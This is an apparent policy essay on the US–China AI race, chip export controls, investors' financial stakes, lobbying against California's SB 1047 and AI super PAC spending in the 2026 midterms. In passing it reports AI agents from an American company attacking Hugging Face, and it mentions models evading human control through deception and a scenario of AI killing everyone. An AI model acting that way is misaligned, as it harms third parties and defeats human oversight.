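None of this commits either country to slowing down. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and a rule about military decisions doesn't limit what companies train. In July Xi said that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has little to lose by making such appeals, because the country that is behind usually gains when the country ahead accepts limits.

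But the clearest public refusal in Shenzhen came from Trump, who told the other leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and wouldn't allow it. Sacks may well be right that China would carry on if the US stopped alone, but the record doesn't show whether China would accept a verifiable limit on both countries, because neither government has offered one.

### When racing makes sense

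A simple game shows how the third premise depends on the size of the risk. The US and China each choose whether to race or to slow down. A country gets 10 points if it races alone and takes the lead, 2 if the other leaves it behind, and 6 if the two stay level. If AI escapes human control, both lose 100 points. Each country that races adds one percentage point to the chance of that, which costs both of them one point on average. The US result comes first in each pair. (The figures are invented.)

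| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

The US gets more by racing whether China slows down (9 instead of 6) or races (4 instead of 1). The same is true for China, so both race and get 4, although both would have got 6 if they had slowed down. Neither gets ahead, and the race only adds danger. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would help both countries, but only if each could check that the other was keeping it.

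Now suppose that each country that races adds five percentage points to the risk.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −3 | −4, −4 |

Here the US does better by slowing down even if China races, because a second racer raises the risk for everyone, including itself. Racing always gains a country 4 points in this game, so slowing down becomes the better choice once a country's own racing adds more than four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A government that took Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent seriously, and thought its own haste caused much of that risk, could therefore have a selfish reason to slow down alone.

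Andreessen would object that being left behind by an authoritarian China would be far worse than 2 points. If being left behind is worth −30, and each racer still adds five percentage points of risk, the US gets −35 by slowing while China races and −4 by racing too. But if China slows, the US gets 6 by slowing and only 5 by racing. Its best choice is to do whatever it expects China to do. Fear of Chinese dominance therefore justifies racing if China races, but it is also a reason to find out whether China would slow down.

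Racing can also be the better choice if China's efforts alone would cause most of the danger, so that American restraint removes little of it, or if American developers would be more careful with the lead. There is some evidence that they would be. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive questions about biology than comparable American models and will help develop attacks on software. Anyone can download it and remove the safeguards it does have. But these tests are about misuse, and the worst known case of loss of control is the attack on Hugging Face by an American company's agents. A developer that hurries to stay ahead also loses some of the time it would have used to make its systems safer.

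Real governments have more choices than this. The US can slow down a little, watch what China does, and speed up again. Its lead of some months makes that less risky than it would be if the two countries were level.

### Selling chips to a rival

Anyone who thinks every month counts would seem to have good reason to keep advanced chips from China. The US restricted their export in 2022. Yet Huang, who tells AI companies to run as fast as they can, lobbied for months to sell Nvidia's chips there. Trump agreed in December 2025, while Sacks was still his AI czar, to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

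The rules that followed in January capped shipments to China at half the number sent to American customers and required independent testing in the US. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that chips passing through the US on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

Huang's reason was that AI systems around the world should run on American technology, and that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. The restrictions had given Chinese companies a strong motive to build their own chips, and Huawei had made real progress. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, US officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer designs could slow China's push for independence. A country that depends on American chips also has more to lose if the US cuts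 it off later. Selling the chips is consistent with wanting to win the race if you think who makes the chips matters more than who builds the next few models.

Democrats in Congress answered that the sales would help China's army and economy. The H200 can train large modern models, so each shipment helps Chinese developers now, while the dependence it is meant to create may never develop. Beijing has also tried to prevent that dependence. It encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were left waiting in Hong Kong. A Georgetown University researcher says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. Several big internet companies still obtained about 10,000 each.

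US policy has since tightened. On 16 November 2026 the government issued a rule restricting Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) calls it the latest step to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models. Exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China more computing power than about 750 H200s. The chips stuck in Hong Kong, which the same administration had allowed to be sold to China, amount to about 800 times that threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

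The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the new rule. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the US would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as Rediff reports.

If the controls work, they weaken the case against slowing down. A lead depends on how fast both countries move, so if a shortage of chips delays Chinese developers by a month, American developers could spend a month on safety without losing ground. If the controls mostly push China to make better chips of its own, as Huang fears, they would give American developers less time for this, and perhaps none in the long run.

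## What the speakers stand to gain

When Huang argues for selling American chips to China, he is also arguing for selling Nvidia's products. That doesn't make him wrong, but he and the investors would mostly earn more if AI developed quickly, and public records give some idea of how much.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia

In January 2026 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it had raised just over $15 billion for new funds. American venture firms raised a total of $66.1 billion in 2025, their weakest year since 2017, according to preliminary figures in Axios's *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). Horowitz put his firm's share of the year's venture money at more than 18 per cent, but it would be nearly 23 per cent on Axios's total. The firm now manages more than $90 billion, according to TechCrunch's *The Venture Firm That Ate Silicon Valley Just Raised Another $15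 Billion*, though most of that money belongs to outside investors.

*Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion in New Funds* (2026), by Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal, lists the new funds. The largest, at $6.75 billion, is for growth investments, usually in well-established companies. Infrastructure, which Casado leads, and apps have $1.7 billion each. Another $1.176 billion is for "American Dynamism", Andreessen Horowitz's name for defence and other businesses that it thinks serve the national interest, and $700 million is for biology and health. The remaining $3 billion is for other strategies. No fund has AI in its name, but an AI company could fit into almost any of them. Andreessen Horowitz has already backed several developers of AI models, including OpenAI, Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral.

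A 2 per cent annual fee on $15 billion would be $300 million a year, however the companies perform. The partners stand to gain more from carried interest, their share of the profits.

Nvidia, a public company, reported revenue of about $130 billion in its financial year to January 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. Nearly nine-tenths of that came from data centres. Huang has long owned between 3 and 4 per cent of the shares. At 3.5 per cent, he gains or loses $3.5 billion whenever the company's value rises or falls by $100 billion. Zuckerberg, who owns roughly an eighth of Meta, is in a similar position. Both men have far more of their own money at risk than a venture partner typically has in a fund.

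### A fund's gains and losses

If a $1 billion fund returns $5 billion, partners who take 20 per cent of the $4 billion profit receive $800 million. If every company in the fund fails, the partners lose only the money they put in themselves, which would be $20 million if they had contributed 2 per cent of the fund.

This can make a worse plan more attractive. Imagine that the partners can choose a cautious plan, which will certainly turn the fund's $1 billion into $2 billion, or a bold one, which has a 30 per cent chance of returning $5 billion and otherwise returns nothing. (These figures are invented too, and leave out fees.)

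| | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Average carried interest | $200 million | $240 million |
| Average left for those who put in money | $1.8 billion | $1.26 billion |

The bold plan is worse for the fund but better on average for the partners, even after counting their own $20 million.

Suppose the bold plan also has a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage to people outside the fund. That is an average loss of $1 billion, more than anyone in the table could gain by choosing the plan. The figures in the table would stay the same unless a court or a regulator made the companies pay for the damage. A fund that started in 2026 will probably have paid out most of its profits by the late 2030s, and the partners would keep that money if the damage came later.

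### What holds the incentive back

Partners would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so $800 million would be no use to them. Someone who believed a deal carried a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone would have to be very reckless to make it for the money.

This protection is weaker when a single deal adds little to the risk. If an investment raised the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, it would lead to 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive. But the partner's own chance of dying would rise by less than the risk most people accept from a year of driving. The partner would receive a large share of the profit and bear almost none of the expected harm.

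Reputation also limits what a firm will risk, since it has to raise a new fund from investors every few years. Axios attributes the weak fundraising of 2025 mainly to venture firms returning too little money, which suggests that investors punish disappointing results. They may also avoid a firm whose companies have hurt people. But venture investors expect most companies to fail, so a risky investment that fails damages a partner's reputation much less than fraud would. Investors also could not penalize a firm after human extinction.

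Diversification probably gives investors more reason to worry about AI risk, at least for disasters that people survive. The pension funds and endowments behind a venture firm own shares across the economy, and Andreessen Horowitz itself invests in medicine and consumer software as well as AI. If an AI system shut down hospitals or banks, many of these investments would lose value. Public anger would also hurt AI companies that had nothing to do with the disaster. An investor whose AI companies are careful therefore has a financial reason to want rules for those that aren't.

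### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Of these speakers, only Sacks has held a White House post while staying a partner in a venture firm. He was a general partner at Craft Ventures and a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work up to 130 days in a year and keep a private job. In September 2025 a group of lawmakers asked him how many days he had worked, because the count wasn't public. They noted that the more flexible ethics rules for such employees depend on the 130-day limit (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

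Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the rule if it judges an official's interest "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. It gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June.

David Sacks and his venture firm, Craft, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). Axios (2025) reported that he was also selling his stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that he began selling his interests in about 90 venture funds.

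When the White House granted Sacks a crypto waiver, he still had shares in two crypto companies, BitGo and Lightning Labs, worth about 2.5 and 1.1 per cent of his assets. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes the White House's reasoning that holdings of under 3.8 per cent of his investment assets were too small to matter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She adds that the public couldn't check this because his financial disclosure form was confidential.

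Kathleen Clark, a law professor specialising in government ethics, told Loizos that a percentage means little without the amount. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) estimates Sacks's fortune at about $2 billion, which would make 3.8 per cent of it $76 million. Clark also objected that the White House had ignored how much the shares might gain, although federal rules require it to consider potential profit. This objection applies especially to shares in young companies. If Sacks's shares had grown tenfold in value, they would have been worth $760 million, more than a quarter of his fortune.

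### The *New York Times* investigation

On 30 November 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation into these interests. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still had, including 449 in companies with ties to AI, and concluded that many could benefit from policies he supported. According to the summary in TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*, the reporters acknowledged that Sacks's public ethics filings omitted the value of his remaining AI and crypto stakes and the dates of his sales, so it was hard to tell whether he had profited from his government work.

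The count of 449 doesn't measure money, since one very successful company can be worth more than hundreds of others. It also depends on what counts as a tie to AI. According to Gizmodo, the *Times* counted 438 "software or hardware" companies that had embraced AI. The two counts add up to more than 708, so many companies must be in both. Almost every software company now uses AI somehow, and some would hardly be affected if the most capable models stopped improving for a year.

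Sacks's lawyers, the defamation firm Clare Locke, replied in a four-page letter. They argued that Congress had created his type of post to bring in experts from business, and that he had taken every step the Office of Government Ethics found necessary. They said he had sold the relevant holdings within the required time, and they called some of the claims "completely made up". Sacks called the story a "nothing burger". The *Times* said it remained confident in its reporting, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025).

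The lawyers mostly defended Sacks's compliance with the rules, which doesn't settle whether he stood to gain. Sacks said on his podcast that the ethics office had concluded he had no conflicts, but he would have needed a White House waiver only if he had a financial interest that could conflict with his work. Clark told NPR, in a report carried by The Public's Radio, that the waivers were a "sham" and resembled "a presidential pardon in advance".

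Sacks also said that the job had cost him a lot of money, and it may well have. He had to sell shares in fast-growing companies, and if xAI later made its investors rich, he missed out. Shontell thinks it unlikely that a man with $2 billion went to Washington mainly to make money, but accepts that he and his friends would naturally benefit if he did the job well. She considers that a minor drawback compared with the benefit of having someone in government who understands technology. This is a reasonable argument for appointing him, but in making it she concedes that he had something to gain.

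The sales changed which AI companies he stood to gain from. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a hostile watchdog group, reports that he gave up shares in some of the giants but kept his place at Craft, whose investments include Replit, which makes AI coding tools, and the defence contractor Anduril. It also notes that the White House AI plan he co-wrote called for the Defense Department to adopt AI widely. A company like Anduril could profit from that even if the most advanced models stopped improving.

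### Which rules would cost them money

Policies to make AI safer would affect these investments in different ways, and some holdings could become more valuable.

| Policy | How it could lower an investment's value | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for new models | Adds costs and delays sales | Large developers that can afford them |
| Liability for harm | Adds damages and insurance costs | Careful developers, makers of testing tools |
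| Limits on open models | Takes free models away from start-ups | Developers that sell closed models |
| A pause in frontier training | Delays growth and cuts chip orders | Developers that are behind |
| Limits on chip exports | Cuts Nvidia's foreign sales | American companies that need chips |

Licensing is hardest on small companies because much of the cost is the same for everyone. If a licence costs $5 million, a start-up with $20 million in the bank has to spend a quarter of its money on it, while a company with $20 billion in sales would barely notice. Andreessen used this kind of argument when he called a patchwork of 50 sets of state laws a "startup killer". Sacks praised an executive order in June 2026 because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz has interests on both sides, since licensing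 that ruined some of its start-ups might protect its stake in OpenAI. But a venture firm has to keep finding new companies to back, so it would probably lose more than it gained if only large companies could enter the market.

How liability rules would affect an investor depends largely on who has to pay. If an app built on another company's model harms a customer, a court could charge the app's maker or the model's developer. A rule that made developers pay would help Andreessen Horowitz's app companies and hurt the model developers it has backed. Stricter liability could also increase sales, because cautious customers such as hospitals might buy more AI if they knew someone would compensate them when it failed.

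Limits on open models would be bad for start-ups that build on them, and for Mistral, which has released many of its models openly. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models, so it would probably lose some business too. OpenAI would benefit from having fewer free competitors.

A pause would reduce the value of a company that investors expect to grow quickly. Suppose a fund expects to sell its stake in five years for $1 billion and wants a return of 25 per cent a year. It should pay no more than about $328 million for the stake today. If a pause delays the sale by a year and nothing else changes, that limit falls to about $262 million, a fifth less. But a pause that applied only to the most capable models would give other developers time to catch up. Even the leaders could save the cost of training their next models and go on selling the current ones. Start-ups that use existing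 models might lose very little.

Export limits also split the investors' interests. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad. Fjeld and Teo of the consultancy ML Strategies report that Sacks urged senators to remove it from a defence bill. According to TheWrap, the *Times* estimated that the looser rules he favoured could bring Nvidia and other chipmakers up to $200 billion in new sales. But an AI start-up in Craft's portfolio might have preferred the Act, because keeping more chips in America could make computing power cheaper. Sacks's interests as a start-up investor therefore don't fully explain his position on exports, although the Revolving Door Project says he also had investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

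Public ownership would affect AI shareholders more directly. In June 2026 Sacks attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to give the government shares in AI companies (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). If a company gave the government a tenth of its shares for nothing, the other owners would lose a tenth of their claim on its profits, even if AI development didn't slow. Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Such stakes might even encourage faster development, because the government would also profit from the companies' growth.

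## Lobbying and election spending against AI regulation

Andreessen Horowitz has also taken its case to parliaments, governors and voters. Some of the claims it and its allies made to them concern technical or legal facts, which are easier to check than predictions about humanity's future.

### The "black box" claim

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz responded to a UK House of Lords committee's call for evidence on large language models. The firm wrote that people who want safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can see their reasoning, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring the integrity of open-source models. A reader's comment on Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024) quotes the sentence in full. The firm used the same passage in a November 2023 letter to President Biden, which LeCun and the video-game programmer John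 Carmack also signed.

If the claim had been true, it would have removed much of the case for existential risk. Engineers could have looked inside a model to see whether it was pursuing a goal they never intended, instead of judging it only by its behaviour in tests.

But the claim was false. Anyone can read the billions of numbers in an open model without understanding what they do. Most of a model's artificial neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things, so studying them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding combinations of neurons that each correspond to a single concept. In October 2023 Anthropic reported that this worked on a small one-layer model, when commercial models had dozens of layers.

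Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model in May 2024. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had published ten predictions about what the work would achieve, and by his count it achieved three. He complained that Anthropic still hadn't shown that its method could find and fix faults better than existing methods. He also thought the company's publicity had helped mislead people into believing that researchers had solved the problem. Commenters answered that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much work remained, and that Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for its own error.

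Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the head of this kind of research at Google DeepMind called the firm's claim "massively against the scientific consensus". By June 2024, Casado and Carmack had both admitted that the claim was false, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter.

Researchers have made progress since. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, though even a small one may contain a billion. Researchers can also follow some chains of reasoning, such as when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", which helps activate "Austin". Amodei expected a reliable way to diagnose faults within five to ten years, but worried that AI might become extremely powerful before then.

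Others have lowered their ambitions, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has turned from trying to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. Three years after the firm gave its evidence, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still write of neural networks, in a survey of the field called *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we do not understand how they work".

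The Lords committee reported in February 2024 that the UK government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). That conclusion suited Andreessen Horowitz, but the committee's fears that Britain would fall behind its competitors and come to rely on foreign technology companies do not depend on the black box claim. The committee also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate.

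### The campaign against SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In its final form it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

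Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in a letter that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken America's position as the world leader in AI. Y Combinator organised a letter from dozens of start-up founders. Lovely's article, a hostile opinion piece, compares several of the opponents' claims with the bill.

| Opponents' claim | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that nobody could possibly use a model for certain harms | Developers had to give "reasonable assurance", and later only to take reasonable care |
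| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Criminal liability covered only people who intentionally lied to the government |
| The bill would burden start-ups | It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI | Developers didn't have to be able to shut down copies outside their control |

The claim about jail is the furthest from the bill's text. An early version made it perjury to lie in a safety certificate, but legislators removed that provision in August 2024. The claim about proof was also wrong when Andreessen Horowitz made it, because the bill then specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

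Opponents had a better argument about start-ups and open models. If a start-up cheaply modified a model that Meta had released, Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that the modified version didn't cause a catastrophe. Meta might then have stopped releasing its best models, and start-ups that the bill exempted would have lost a free source of technology. The bill's text didn't rule this out, but it was a prediction about how Meta would behave, and opponents often presented it as a fact about the law.

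Lovely describes how such claims gained authority as they spread. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers, without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. The bill also had expert supporters, including more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

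California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Several members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties.

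They were right about the lack of evidence, but the bill would have required audits and incident reports, which are a way of gathering it. Newsom's message didn't repeat the claims about jail or proof, so it is hard to tell whether those claims influenced him.

### "Little Tech" and the laws that followed

In July 2024, while fighting SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz launched a political programme for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Its 2025 submission to the US government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness*, says that federal policy must prioritise start-ups. In the submission, the firm discloses that it is a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers.

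Rules place an extra burden on small companies, and the usual remedy is to exempt them, as SB 1047 did by covering only very expensive models. Concern for Little Tech is therefore a good reason to set a high cost threshold, but a much weaker reason to leave the largest developers unregulated.

Wiener tried again with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and general duty to take reasonable care. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, whose main author was state assembly member Alex Bores. It imposes similar duties from January 2027. Other state laws on AI deal with much narrower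 problems, such as Illinois's 2025 ban on using AI to provide therapy.

### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future wants a single set of federal rules that would override stronger state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million.

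NDTV Profit reports that the group said it had $140 million committed, but the tracker lists only $80.8 million in disclosed donations to its committees. An affiliated non-profit doesn't have to name its donors, which may explain some of the difference. Brockman also backed out of giving another $25 million he had promised, after many OpenAI employees objected.

Meta announced $65 million for two groups as part of its own plans for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

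Leading the Future put much of its money into primaries, in which a party chooses its candidate. In a district that one party nearly always wins, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Few people vote in these primaries and many don't know the candidates, so advertising can have more effect. In March the group backed the winners of three Republican primaries in such districts, spending at least $500,000 on each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

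The network's main target was Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It reported spending $8.2 million against him and nothing against any other candidate, according to the tracker. He lost in June. But Public First, a rival group that wants stricter oversight, had spent $15 million supporting him, so the attack advertisements alone probably don't explain his defeat.

Anthropic is Public First's largest known backer. It pledged $20 million in February, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it eventually supplied half of the $80 million that the group's political arm raised. By the two groups' own figures, the side that wants more regulation outspent the side that wants less.

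### Advertisements about other things

Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of talking about whatever mattered to voters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the group's advertisements would discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, and might not mention AI at all. A voter persuaded by an advertisement about immigration wasn't giving an opinion on AI regulation, let alone on extinction. The group's spokesman was blunter with the newspaper, saying that America shouldn't cede its technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

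### Checking the $115 million

The *New York Times* calculated during the midterm campaign that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given more than $115 million, making them the biggest known donors at that point. The figure covers disclosed federal contributions, according to Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley Powerhouse Outspending Musk and Soros*.

The total given for Andreessen Horowitz's midterm donations seems about right. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* lists $47.5 million for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, $12 million for Trump's super PAC and $900,000 for the Republican National Committee. Adding the $50 million for Leading the Future brings the sum to $110.4 million, and smaller gifts could easily make up the rest. After the election, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler,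 2026) reported almost the same total, $116 million.

Less than half of that money went to a group that campaigns on AI, so not all of it was spending against AI regulation. Musk also later overtook the firm, which had been the largest donor. He had given $85 million when the *Times* made its comparison, but he ended up spending more than $445 million on the election, according to NDTV Profit.

### The midterm results

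Both AI groups claimed success in November. NDTV Profit published these figures while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for Public First's, but many of them had safe seats. Suppose that 40 of the 48 were certain to win whatever anyone spent, and that only one of the other eight won. The group would have the same success rate, although it would have lost nearly every race in which its money could have mattered. (The split is invented.)

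The group did badly in some of the close races. It and a related committee spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after the group's Republican arm spent more than $500,000 supporting them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, says that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This seems inconsistent with 41 wins out of 48 unless Stan's claim leaves out the safe seats.

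Neither group did much in the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to The Intercept, they held back once they saw how unpopular AI and its data centres had become.

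Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat it helped elect to Congress, wants federal "guardrails".

### What voters want

Most Americans seem to want more regulation than they expect to get. In a Pew survey that the Los Angeles Times reported in February, 58 per cent were concerned that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. On election day, two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

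These polls don't show that most people fear extinction, because someone who thinks AI is harmful may be worried about a job or an electricity bill. Miller and colleagues report that Democrats won in Texas and Ohio partly by campaigning against data centres. But Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that the AI they were creating might wipe out humanity.

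AI isn't yet among the issues that matter most to voters, according to HR NEWS, so a politician who ignores their opinions on it may not lose votes. But Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money.

Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to prevent new rules therefore needs only 41 senators on its side. But a federal law overriding state laws would ordinarily need 60 votes too, and without one, the laws in California and New York stay in force.

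## Accelerationists in US federal AI policy since 2025

Congress hasn't passed a broad AI law, including one that would override state AI laws, so Trump has made most federal AI policy through executive orders and voluntary agreements. He can sign or drop an order in a day, which gives a few trusted advisers more influence than they would have over a bill in Congress. Several of his AI advisers came from venture capital firms, including Andreessen's and Thiel's.

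### Who held which post

| Person | Post since 2025 | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar, then co-chair of the president's science council | Co-founder of Craft Ventures |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Michael Kratsios | The president's science adviser and co-chair of the council | Chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, later an executive at the AI company Scale |
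| JD Vance | Vice president | Worked at one of Thiel's venture firms, then co-founded his own |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the agency that manages federal staff | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz |

Sacks left the White House in March 2026, although some accounts say May. According to the Reuters reporter Bose, he told Bloomberg Television on 26 March that his time as a special government employee was over. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an administration official who confirmed it. Sacks reportedly helped to stop an executive order that May. If so, he did it as a private investor with an advisory role, not as the official in charge of AI.

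The day before Sacks left, Trump appointed the first 13 members of the science council. The appointees named in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) include Andreessen, Huang, Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks. Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) cites Scientific American's count of 12 executives and one academic researcher. The council can advise the president but can't issue or block rules.

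A career in venture capital doesn't make someone an accelerationist, so these officials' decisions are better evidence of their views than their CVs are. The officials haven't all given the same reasons for those decisions.

### Replacing Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. One danger he listed was a model that could evade human control through deception, so the order was based partly on the fear that Andreessen calls a category error.

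Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The new order didn't mention the risk of losing control of AI. It required an action plan within 180 days, and the officials responsible for writing the plan included the special advisor for AI and crypto, the post held by David Sacks.

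Sacks supported the change, but he may not have caused it. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order, five months before Trump picked Sacks. Investors could have influenced that promise, since Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June and Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July. But donors often support a candidate because they already like his policies.

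Vance gave the best-known defence of the new policy at an international summit in Paris that February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, which is Andreessen's argument about Bootleggers.

Vance later seemed to take the risk fairly seriously, and he hadn't said in Paris that it was zero. In an interview with the *New York Times* that May, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between American and Chinese developers can end with AI killing everyone. When the interviewer asked whether the government could call a pause if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. His case for speed therefore seems closer to Sacks's argument about China than to Huang's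 claim that the risk is zero.

### The Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then both secretary of state and national security adviser. The plan is the clearest record of the AI policies Sacks was willing to endorse. Much of it is what an accelerationist would want, including fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and support for open models.

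The plan also has a section on research into interpretability and control. It states that people understand the inner workings of frontier models poorly, and that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz had told the British and American governments that researchers had resolved this problem. The plan, which Sacks and Kratsios signed, therefore contradicts one of the investors' main technical claims.

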